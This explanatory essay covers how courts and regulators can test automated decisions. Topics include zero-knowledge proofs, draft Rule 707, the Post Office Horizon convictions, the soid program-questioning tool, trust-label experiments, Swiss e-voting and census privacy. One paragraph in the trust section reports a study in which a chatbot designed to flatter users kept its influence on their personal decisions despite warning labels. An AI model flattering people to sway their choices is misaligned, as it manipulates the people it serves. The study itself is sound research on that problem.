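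In lawsuits over trade secrets, such as customer lists or computer programs, a company may have to show its secrets to a competitor in order to win. If it refuses, it may lose for lack of evidence. Disclosure poses a similar problem for people who must reveal their identity to prove their age, and for regulators whose tools become easy to evade once published.

A dispute over customer lists shows the appeal and limits of using multiparty computation in court. Suppose a company that supplies dentists accuses a former salesman of copying its list of 5,000 customers. The salesman's new employer has a list of 3,000. Neither company knows the other's list or wants to reveal its own, so they need multiparty computation. Each company first commits to its list, and the computation then reveals only that the lists share 2,400 names.

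The overlap could be due to chance rather than copying. If the region has 6,000 dentists, two lists of these sizes drawn up independently would share about 2,500 names. Matching misspellings or private notes about customers would be better evidence of copying, so the companies should compare those too. The computation also cannot detect whether the new employer deleted 1,000 names before committing to its list. The court would need a sworn statement, old backups or a witness to establish that.

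Bamberger and colleagues' criteria for deciding when to use these proofs include specificity, efficiency and better enforcement. Specificity matters especially in court, because the claimant's lawyer may not know in advance what is wrong with the agency's formula. If the agency chose which statements to prove, it could prove many true ones without revealing the flaw.

The judge should not let the agency offer proofs instead of disclosing its formula to a neutral expert. The proofs are most useful after the expert has read the formula. The claimant, and other claimants who were not in court, can then use them to check the expert's main findings themselves.

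Few judges will have seen a zero-knowledge proof. Bamberger and colleagues searched the legal literature in 2020 and found only a few dozen mentions of the technique and two substantive discussions, one of them in the 2017 article on accountable algorithms by Kroll and others.

### American rules on AI evidence

Once the parties have exchanged their evidence, a judge may have to decide whether to admit it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. If an expert relies on an AI system, the rule covers the system too. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a witness only pressed a button and knows nothing about how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, quoted in Solum (2026),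 gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, and writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The first draft would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Critics thought this far too broad. The American Association for Justice warned that the draft could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already offering AI evidence without experts.

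In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. A party would have to give notice of the evidence and show that:

- it will help the judge or jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the system applied those methods reliably to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

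The committee's draft note lists factors a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, although validation studies could still justify admitting it.

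The committee did not send the new draft out for public comment, and Rule 707 is not in force. At the committee's discussion with outside experts on 15 October 2026, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts evidence about what someone said outside court. The committee doubts that hearsay law applies, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and an AI system cannot be cross-examined in the same way.

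AI is hard to define, and this matters to the benefits agency. The draft covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. This definition would probably include a simple weighted sum that predicts fraud. It might also include a program that calculates benefits, though few people would call that AI.

The draft's list is a useful guide to preparing evidence, whether or not the draft ever becomes law. An expert could use the agency's log and commitments to reproduce the claimant's score, but that would not make the score good evidence that she committed fraud. Inspectors found fraud in only 414 of the 1,600 claims that the agency picked using the score, or 26 per cent. If the agency had to prove that fraud was more likely than not, the score alone would not be enough. The score is much better evidence that the agency picked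 her claim under its usual rule, which is the point in dispute when she says that someone singled her out. A judge should ask what each piece of computer evidence is meant to prove before deciding whether it is reliable.

### England's presumption and the Post Office convictions

Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", and its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette.

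The presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions of sub-postmasters, the people who ran local Post Office branches. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in their accounts. Prosecutors treated the shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting, but the system was faulty. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes the presumption as rebuttable, so in principle a sub-postmaster could have overturned it with evidence that Horizon was at fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists other obstacles, including incomplete disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among everyone involved, judges included.

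Even a system that nearly always works can produce many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 monthly accounts a year, and the system invents a shortfall in one in every 10,000 accounts. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 36, a quarter of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. A court that hears only about the system's general reliability would not learn what share of the reported shortfalls are false.

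The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) argues that the party relying on software evidence should have to prove it reliable, because defendants cannot be expected to explain a system that even experts struggle with. The UK government worries that a duty to prove that every device works could slow prosecutions, since fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. The presumption that computers work correctly apparently still stood in December 2025, when *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) proposed revising it.

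Courts could reduce the burden by making the presumption conditional. An operator would have to disclose the software version, the known faults, and the records behind the disputed result before the other side had to identify a specific reason for doubt. The operator would have to disclose very little for the time stamp on an ordinary text message, but much more for a system whose output is the main evidence that somebody stole money.

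Signed receipts might have exposed the false shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, whereas an append-only log would only have preserved them. If each branch had kept its own receipt for every transaction, a sub-postmaster could have compared the receipts with the central accounts and shown a court where the two differed.

### Questioning a program

A lawyer can ask a human witness what they would have done in other circumstances. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that answers such questions about a program. An investigator can ask what the program did, and whether, under different facts, it might have done something else or would always have acted in a certain way.

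The tool works in four steps:

1. The investigator takes the recorded facts of the case, such as the position of another car, and fixes some of them while letting others vary.
2. Soid runs the program with symbols in place of the facts that vary. Wherever the program chooses between two paths, soid follows each path that is possible and notes the condition for taking it. This is called *symbolic execution*, and it turns the program into a logical formula.
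3. The investigator names a behaviour, such as "the car moves".
4. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, looks for a case that settles the question.

Let *φ* be the facts the investigator specifies, *Π* the formula for the program, and *β* the behaviour. For a "might" question, the solver looks for a case in which *φ*, *Π* and *β* are all true. If it finds one, the answer is yes, and the investigator gets the case as an example. For a "would" question, it looks for a case in which *φ* and *Π* are true but *β* is false. If no such case exists, the program would always have behaved that way given those facts. Otherwise, the investigator gets the case as a counterexample. For both, soid excludes what actually happened, so that the solver cannot return the real events as the answer to a hypothetical question.

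The solver can cover a huge number of cases at once. In one example, the investigator lets the other car's position vary between 1.0 and 1.5. The usual 64-bit format can represent over two quadrillion numbers in that range, too many to test one by one.

Judson and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way enters a junction after detecting that another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault in any case, but the company's liability may depend on why the car entered the junction. The car may have made a reasonable mistake about the signal, or it may have been designed so recklessly that it ignored the risk of a crash. It may also have been designed to cause crashes whenever it could do so without an obvious traffic violation, perhaps for insurance fraud.

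The investigator first asks whether a different turn signal might have led the car to stay where it was. The investigator then asks whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. A careful car would have no reason to wait then, but a malicious one might wait to lure the other car in front of it.

| Design | Might it have stayed put with a different signal? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
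|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Malicious | No | Yes |

If the answer to the first question is yes, the investigator can skip the second. The example also shows why a court should be careful with explanations in words. The reasonable car and the malicious car could both produce the explanation that moving forward seemed unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Only the answers about other situations show that their goals differ.

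None of this requires a program to have intentions. Judson and colleagues compare it with the way courts treat people. A court cannot replay a defendant's thoughts, so it infers a purpose when the facts fit purposeful behaviour. The answers can likewise support a finding that a company released a car that behaved as if it was meant to cause harm. They leave it to lawmakers and courts to decide how the law should then treat the company.

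In the crash tests, the simulated car had learned to drive by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. A second case involves a *decision tree*, a model that sorts people using a series of simple questions. The tree was correct, but the surrounding program misused it and put a patient in the wrong health-risk category. Soid analyses the code as it runs, including the steps before and after the model, so it can expose such an error, which an expert who examined only the tree would have missed. A similar fault could occur at the benefits agency if a program passed yearly income to a score designed for monthly income.

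The claimant's lawyer could use the solver to check whether the agency's program would have left alone every claim with no missing payslips and at most six address changes, whatever the claimant's postcode, gender, birth month and other answers. Under the announced formula, such a claim scores at most 18, which is below the cut-off of 20, so the solver would find no exception. If a programmer had secretly added 50 points for one combination of postcode, gender and birth month, the solver would return that combination, even if the lawyer did not know whom the official had targeted.

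With 2,000 postcodes, two genders, 12 birth months and 30 yes-or-no answers, the question covers about 360 trillion possible claims. Testing them one by one would take more than 50 years at the speed Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for a small scoring model.

The investigator needs to understand only the inputs and outputs, so a neutral expert could run soid on the secret formula while both lawyers ask questions. The judge would have to limit the questions, because enough answers would reveal the formula's weights. The expert must also confirm that the program matches the agency's published commitment.

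Soid can show what a program would have tried to do, but it has no model of how other drivers react, so it cannot show whether a different choice would have prevented the crash. The investigator must also set a time limit for the decision, because a program might otherwise run forever in a new situation. The investigator can also invent a scenario that could hardly occur, so the other side should be free to object, as it would to a speculative question put to a human witness.

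Large models are the most serious obstacle. The number of paths through a program can double with each branch, and Judson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computing than testing and scales less well. It suits scoring formulas, small decision trees and compact control programs, but language models with billions of parameters are far too large for it. If a language model had processed the claimant's file, an expert could still rerun it on altered versions of the file, but would learn only about the versions tested.

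### What an expert should tell the judge about a proof

The answers from soid are in ordinary language, but a zero-knowledge proof is a file of numbers that a program accepts or rejects, so the judge depends on an expert to explain what acceptance means. The expert should begin by stating the exact claim, which in the claimant's case might be, "The formula that the agency sealed in January, applied to the facts sealed in this claimant's record, gives a score at or above the cut-off."

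That sentence is much narrower than "the computer made the right decision". It does not cover whether the facts were true, whether the formula was lawful, or whether people with high scores tend to commit fraud. The expert should state these omissions before the other side asks.

The expert should then list the assumptions behind the proof. Some are mathematical, while others concern ordinary human mistakes.

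| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | How the other side can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find two files with the same hash | The agency could have swapped the formula after January | Ask whether anyone has published a practical attack on the hash function |
| A hash can safely stand in for a random choice of the test point | The agency could have built a false proof | Ask whether cryptographers have attacked this type of proof system |
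| Somebody destroyed their part of the setup secret (only some systems need this) | People holding all the parts could forge proofs | Ask who took part and how they destroyed their parts |
| The equations match the formula | The proof could be valid for a different rule | Have an expert rerun 1,000 claims with ordinary code and compare |
| The checking program has no serious bug | It could accept a false proof | Use a second program by other developers, and feed both some damaged proofs |

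The assumption about the random choice is a *heuristic*, meaning that experience supports it but nobody has proved it for the hash functions in use. Cryptographers have constructed artificial proof systems for which it fails. This doesn't justify rejecting every proof that relies on the assumption, but the judge should hear that the guarantee depends on it, and an expert who calls the proof "mathematically certain" hides that.

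Very small probabilities can mislead in the same way. The chance that a false proof passes the arithmetic test may be less than one in 10^70. If the chance that a programmer made an important mistake when turning the formula into equations is one in 1,000, that second figure matters far more. The expert should give both figures and explain the basis for the second. In the mortgage study by Uddin and colleagues, for example, the calibration proofs were valid, but the formula they proved was doubtful.

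A demonstration may help more than a lecture. The expert can check the genuine proof in court, then change one digit of the recorded outcome and show that the check now fails. The claimant's expert should be able to repeat this on a different computer with different software. The judge can also draw on the warning to juries in the draft of Rule 707 that nobody should assume evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

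If the proof withstands these challenges, the claimant has probably lost her argument that someone singled her out when the agency picked her claim. She can still win on the six-week delay that followed, because the proof covers only the calculation of her score. To decide whether the agency caused her undue hardship, the judge needs the officer's notes, the claimant's bank statements and probably the officer's testimony.

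## Finding out whether the evidence earns trust

Even if an expert satisfies the judge that the agency picked a claimant's file under its usual rule, the claimant may still be convinced that somebody had a grudge against her. In a 2016 article for the London School of Economics, Kroll warned that showing a system only to a court or regulator may not convince sceptics, and argued for evidence that the public can check too. Kroll also noted that traditional lotteries gain trustworthiness from public ceremonies, such as televised draws. But viewers would probably be just as reassured by a televised draw if the balls were weighted.

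### Why a rise in trust can be a bad result

Suppose a regulator tries out three interfaces on reviewers. Half of the systems they examine are sound, and the other half contain a serious fault that the regulator has planted. The results might look like this:

| Interface | Sound systems accepted | Faulty systems accepted | All systems accepted | Difference between sound and faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
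| The agency's own summary | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| The same summary with an official seal | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 5 points |
| The summary, the log and the proofs | 88% | 35% | 61.5% | 53 points |

The seal would score best in a survey of overall trust, but reviewers who see it accept nearly every faulty system. The log and proofs are by far the best interface because reviewers who see them reject most of the faulty systems, although they accept slightly fewer systems in total than reviewers who see the plain summary.

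*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) also treats appropriate reliance as the goal, but notes that many studies still ask people for a single overall rating of their trust. A regulator cannot tell from such a rating whether people trust the right systems.

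### Experiments with explanations

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared giving people access to a government algorithm with explaining the decision to them. The scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanations raised perceived trustworthiness more than access did, and part of the effect extended to the human official. The effects differed between the two scenarios, so the benefits agency cannot assume that a result about visas applies to fraud checks.

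Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. They confirmed that explanations raise trust but found that access matters too. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* as "mixed".

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation strengthened people's trust and their trust-related behaviour. Their second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions for getting the result a person wanted from the service. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an agency could win trust with an explanation that is irrelevant or even false.

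These experiments varied what people learned about a system. To find out whether explanations produce warranted trust, researchers would also have to vary whether the system was right.

### Experiments with certificates and proofs

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came close to testing whether a mathematical proof earns ordinary people's trust. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. The first group had an automated adviser with no assurance of quality. The second had an automated adviser supposedly certified by TÜV, a German body known for checking cars. The third read that a formal proof guaranteed that their automated adviser worked correctly and took account of their preferences. The fourth had a human adviser.

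| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average sum handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Automated, formally proved | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. The 95 per cent interval for the proof's effect runs from about −0.34 to 0.10 points, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least with this description of the proof. People gave the adviser with the proof about €4,300 more than the adviser without assurance, but the interval for that difference runs from about −€3,000 to €12,000. Tausch and colleagues emphasise the medians, €65,000 and €50,000. The medians are weak evidence because many people chose round numbers, and a few different choices can move a median by thousands of euros.

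The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, though the introduction they read explained little about how the adviser chose investments. An agency that advertised its proofs could give claimants the same false sense of understanding.

Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. They said market conditions were part of the reason. Participants rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, a far larger difference than the certificate or proof had made. Similarly, a claimant whose payments stopped for six weeks will probably judge the benefits agency's system by that interruption, whatever the agency has proved.

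The experiment used imaginary money, and Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain formal verification at length. It also did not include an adviser with a false certificate or a faulty proof, so it could not measure whether people trusted the right adviser.

The reputation of whoever issues a seal seems to matter more than its technical strength. In an earlier experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system but raised it among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, although they understood these least. Even people who work with privacy software disagree about proofs. In *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024), some users thought a library should supply proofs for the few people willing to check them, while others relied on the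 software's openness or the support of the research community.

A seal can also reduce trust. *Why So Skeptical?* reports an online experiment with 757 people, in which those who were sceptical of a website's seal became more mistrustful of the company behind the site.

Labels that can show a bad grade have a stronger effect. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Trust and willingness to use the product both rose with the grade. But Pfeuffer had assigned the labels at random and never told participants what a product had to do to earn green, so they would presumably have followed wrong labels just as readily.

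Participants trusted products without a label about as much as those with a yellow one. An employer in New York that publishes no bias audit may therefore lose little trust. A regulator could respond by grading every system on its register and giving the lowest grade to those whose operators file nothing.

People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. The two strongest warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but did not reduce its influence. To learn whether a warning works, a regulator should therefore count the decisions it changes.

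### Internet voting in Switzerland

Elections test a guarantee under much harsher conditions than an online survey does. Swiss cantons have held more than 300 trials of internet voting since 2004, according to the Federal Chancellery's *E-voting*. Federal law permits internet voting only under strict requirements. The operator must publish the source code, and independent experts commissioned by the Chancellery examine the system and how the cantons run it.

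The system must also be completely verifiable, which means that voters can check their own votes and auditors can check the count. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a different code for every possible answer. After she votes, the servers send back the code for the answer they received, and she compares it with her sheet. If malicious software on her computer had changed her "yes" to "no", it would need to show her the code for "yes" to hide the change. It doesn't have that code, and with four-digit codes a guess would be correct once in 10,000 attempts on average. After voting closes, auditors check mathematical proofs that the servers shuffled and decrypted the votes without changing any.

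In March 2019 the cryptographers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a serious flaw in the proof of shuffling. The proof relied on a type of commitment which, in its simplest form, is

*c* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*,

where *m* is the hidden value, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. The commitment is secure only if nobody knows the number *a* for which *h* = *g*^*a*. Anyone who knows *a* can replace *m* with another value *m′* and choose

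*r′* = *r* + (*m* − *m′*)/*a*.

The commitment stays the same, because *m′* + *a* · *r′* equals *m* + *a* · *r*. The published code did not ensure that *a* was unknown to the servers, so a dishonest server could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check.

No canton had yet used that version in an election, but researchers soon found a flaw in the voters' own check, which cantons were already using. The Chancellery began a review of internet voting in March 2019, according to *Swiss canton suspends e-voting after 2,048 ballots lost to USB failure* (2026), and Briefly's *Swiss e-vote snafu leaves 2,048 ballots unreadable* reports that the earlier attempt to introduce it ended that year. The loss of trust was warranted, and publishing the code contributed to it by letting outsiders find flaws that the official reviewers had missed.

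Trials resumed with a revised system in 2023. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau first used it in the national vote of 18 June. In August the government licensed the same three cantons to use it in the October parliamentary elections, and Graubünden received a licence in November, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*.

The next failure came in the national vote of 8 March 2026, when Basel-Stadt received 2,048 electronic votes and could not decrypt them. No false proofs were involved. Swissinfo (2026) reports that all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed. The canton kept them on USB sticks protected by PINs. It lost access to the votes much as the cryptographers' association had when a trustee lost part of its election key. A voter in Basel could have confirmed that the ballot box held her vote, but nobody could count it. The lost votes did not affect the national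 result.

The Chancellery had hired the security company Orange Cyberdefense to assess whether the cantons, including Basel-Stadt, met the rules. Such an assessment can't guarantee that staff will handle a USB stick correctly on the day.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of 2026 and ordered an outside analysis, and prosecutors opened criminal proceedings. Trials continued in Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau because the fault was unrelated to the Swiss Post system they use. This selective response is close to what warranted trust requires, since people should lose confidence in the part that failed. But the other cantons also need keys to open their ballot boxes, so they should prove in a rehearsal that their backups work.

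### The American census and differential privacy

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed figures while keeping every person's answers confidential. For the 2020 census, it stopped protecting answers by swapping records between areas and instead used differential privacy, which adds noise to the figures to limit how much they reveal about any one person. Officials said that faster computers, voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

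The bureau introduced the change badly. In July 2018 it asked the public which census data they used and why. Bouk and boyd point out in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the bureau did not disclose in the request that it was planning a major change in how it produced the data. Its chief scientist, John Abowd, announced the plan on a government blog a month later.

Early tests alarmed many users, who feared that the noise would make the figures useless for drawing voting districts. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method but did not succeed. Mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures, but this does not show that they trusted them, because they had no other official figures for the purpose.

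A later lawsuit in Florida alleged that differential privacy was part of the reason the state missed out on two seats in Congress, according to Columbia Gorge News. Differential privacy cannot have had that effect, because the bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats. The suit also challenged *imputation*, a way of filling in missing answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026) reports that the suit sought revised 2020 figures and a ban on both methods in 2030.

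A court dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. They refiled, lost again in July because they lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake in the case), and appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The motion lists only two questions, whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued too late, so differential privacy is no longer at issue.

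A policy change, rather than a court ruling, stopped the method. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned added noise in all new statistical products. The ban covers differential privacy, record swapping and synthetic data, as the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains. The bureau can now protect confidentiality only by publishing less detail or, as a last resort, withholding figures. The department said that noise had undermined confidence in its products, but it gave no examples when NPR asked for them.

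Coarser tables may win more confidence without being more useful. Abowd expects most mapmakers to find such data unusable for drawing districts. Critics also object to how the department made the change. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticizes a "jarring lack of transparency". The department thus repeated the bureau's 2018 mistake of explaining a decision only after making it.

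*Differential Perspectives*, an essay by boyd and Sarathy (2022, reposted 2026), gives the fullest account of why trust broke down. They describe a battle over uncertainty, trust and legitimacy. Census figures had always been uncertain, but many people treated them as exact counts. Under record swapping, a small town's table might have included several households from elsewhere, and readers could not tell. With differential privacy, the bureau announced that it was adding errors. By this account, people's trust had been partly unwarranted, and they lost it when the bureau adopted a more candid method. Boyd and Sarathy argue that better technology and communication will not be enough to rebuild trust.

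Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, defend their tests of the new system against the essay's criticism, arguing that such tests are useful even without perfectly accurate figures for comparison. They are right that users need this information, because someone drawing a district has to know whether its population count is likely to be off by five people or 500.

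Differential privacy guaranteed confidentiality, but the loudest objections were about accuracy. The Census Bureau plans to publish sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. It could learn more by giving mapmakers and health planners a realistic task with each kind of table and counting how often they make the wrong decision.

### Planting errors in the benefits agency's evidence

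The benefits agency's regulator can run a test of this kind before relying on the new interface. The regulator would prepare files about a mock agency with invented claimants, so that no real person loses money. Half of the files would be sound, and each of the others would contain one fault. The faults should include some that the proofs cannot detect.

| Planted fault | Does an automatic check fail? | What the reviewer has to notice |
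|---|---|---|
| The agency changes its formula in March without announcing it | Yes | The first claim with an invalid proof |
| The log omits 50 claims | Only if somebody checks a receipt | A receipt without a matching entry |
| An official enters savings of 9,000 instead of 900 | No | A bank statement that contradicts the record |
| A data-cleaning rule hides most of the gap between two groups | No | The difference between the gap with the rule and without it |
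| The sealed formula counts every bank deposit as income | No | A conflict between the formula and the benefits act |

The reviewers should be people who would use the interface, such as the regulator's auditors, legislative staff, retired judges, and claimants with their advisers. Students or the general public are poor substitutes. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers pay them for accurate answers. It also reports that a right of appeal raises trust only slightly.

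Suppose 40 reviewers take part. A random half use the agency's present summary, and the rest use the log, proofs and plain-language report. Everyone gets 12 files, six of them faulty, but nobody knows how many. Before opening the evidence, each reviewer reads only the claimant's complaint and the agency's letter, and decides whether to accept the agency's account. The reviewer decides again at the end. The regulator might get these results:

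| Count | Present summary | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 48 of 120 | 78 of 120 |
| False alarms on sound files | 36 of 120 | 14 of 120 |
| Average time for each file | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Wrong decisions put right | 30 | 74 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 18 | 10 |

A reviewer should get credit for finding an error only if they name it, because otherwise someone who rejects every file would score perfectly. The false alarms show how often an overly suspicious reviewer rejects sound files.

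If the reviewers' judgements were independent, about 60 faulty files for each interface would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 65 per cent in the share of errors found. But a careful reviewer tends to be careful with every file, so the regulator should allow for about 120, or six faulty files for each of twenty reviewers.

The extra time comes to 60 hours across 240 files, or two hours for each additional error found. But in ordinary work, perhaps only one file in 50 is faulty, so reviewers would have to read 200 files and spend 50 extra hours to find one more error. The regulator might therefore use the full interface only for disputed claims and a random sample of the rest.

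The regulator should also report the results for each kind of fault separately. A green tick beside a valid proof might help reviewers find an unannounced formula but discourage them from checking whether the announced formula is lawful. If reviewers found 50 per cent of the unlawful formulas without the tick but only 30 per cent with it, the interface could prompt them to compare the formula with the act and record their conclusion before it displays the tick.

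Reviewers may dislike these compulsory steps, but the regulator should not choose an interface because its users enjoy it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing research literature, cites earlier evidence that such steps reduce over-reliance on AI but that people rate them as less useful. In the study itself, 22 of 63 participants (35 per cent) said, after using the system only briefly, that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking.

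People also look harder when they know they are taking a test. After the trial, the regulator could mix invented faulty files into routine reviews, at a rate of about one in 50, and check whether reviewers still find the same share of errors. The log would label these files, but reviewers would not see the labels. The regulator should replace the faults regularly, because reviewers will learn to recognise them.

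### Whether audits lend unearned credibility

Critics of audits worry that a faulty system will look respectable once an auditor has approved some part of it. Tausch and colleagues cite evidence of this from outside AI, in a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops. The seal covered business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were better. A claimant could similarly mistake a proof of procedural regularity, which shows that the agency applied the same rule to everyone, for proof that the agency decided their case correctly.

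An operator can enjoy unearned credibility even without an audit. Pfeuffer's participants gave middling trust to products they knew almost nothing about. The experiments with certificates and proofs also suggest that a seal alone often does little to raise the public's trust. This is less reassuring for courts and legislatures, which may defer to an official report more readily than a shopper does to a seal. No experiment seems to have tested how judges react to a zero-knowledge proof.

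A better answer is to make the auditor's approval informative. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies run faulty systems, and an auditor approves 95 per cent of the sound systems but also 80 per cent of the faulty ones. The auditor issues 92 certificates, 16 of them (17 per cent) to agencies with faulty systems. Since 20 per cent of all the systems are faulty, a certificate adds very little information. If the auditor approved only 20 per cent of the faulty systems, four of 80 certificates (5 per cent) would be wrong. A judge or a claimant might not be able to tell the first auditor's certificates from the second's.

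The regulator can test auditors with the same planted errors as other reviewers and require every certificate to state how many the auditor found and how many false alarms they raised. The certificate should also list important questions the audit did not cover, such as whether the formula was lawful. The regulator has to appoint the auditor, because an agency with something to hide would choose the one with the worst score.
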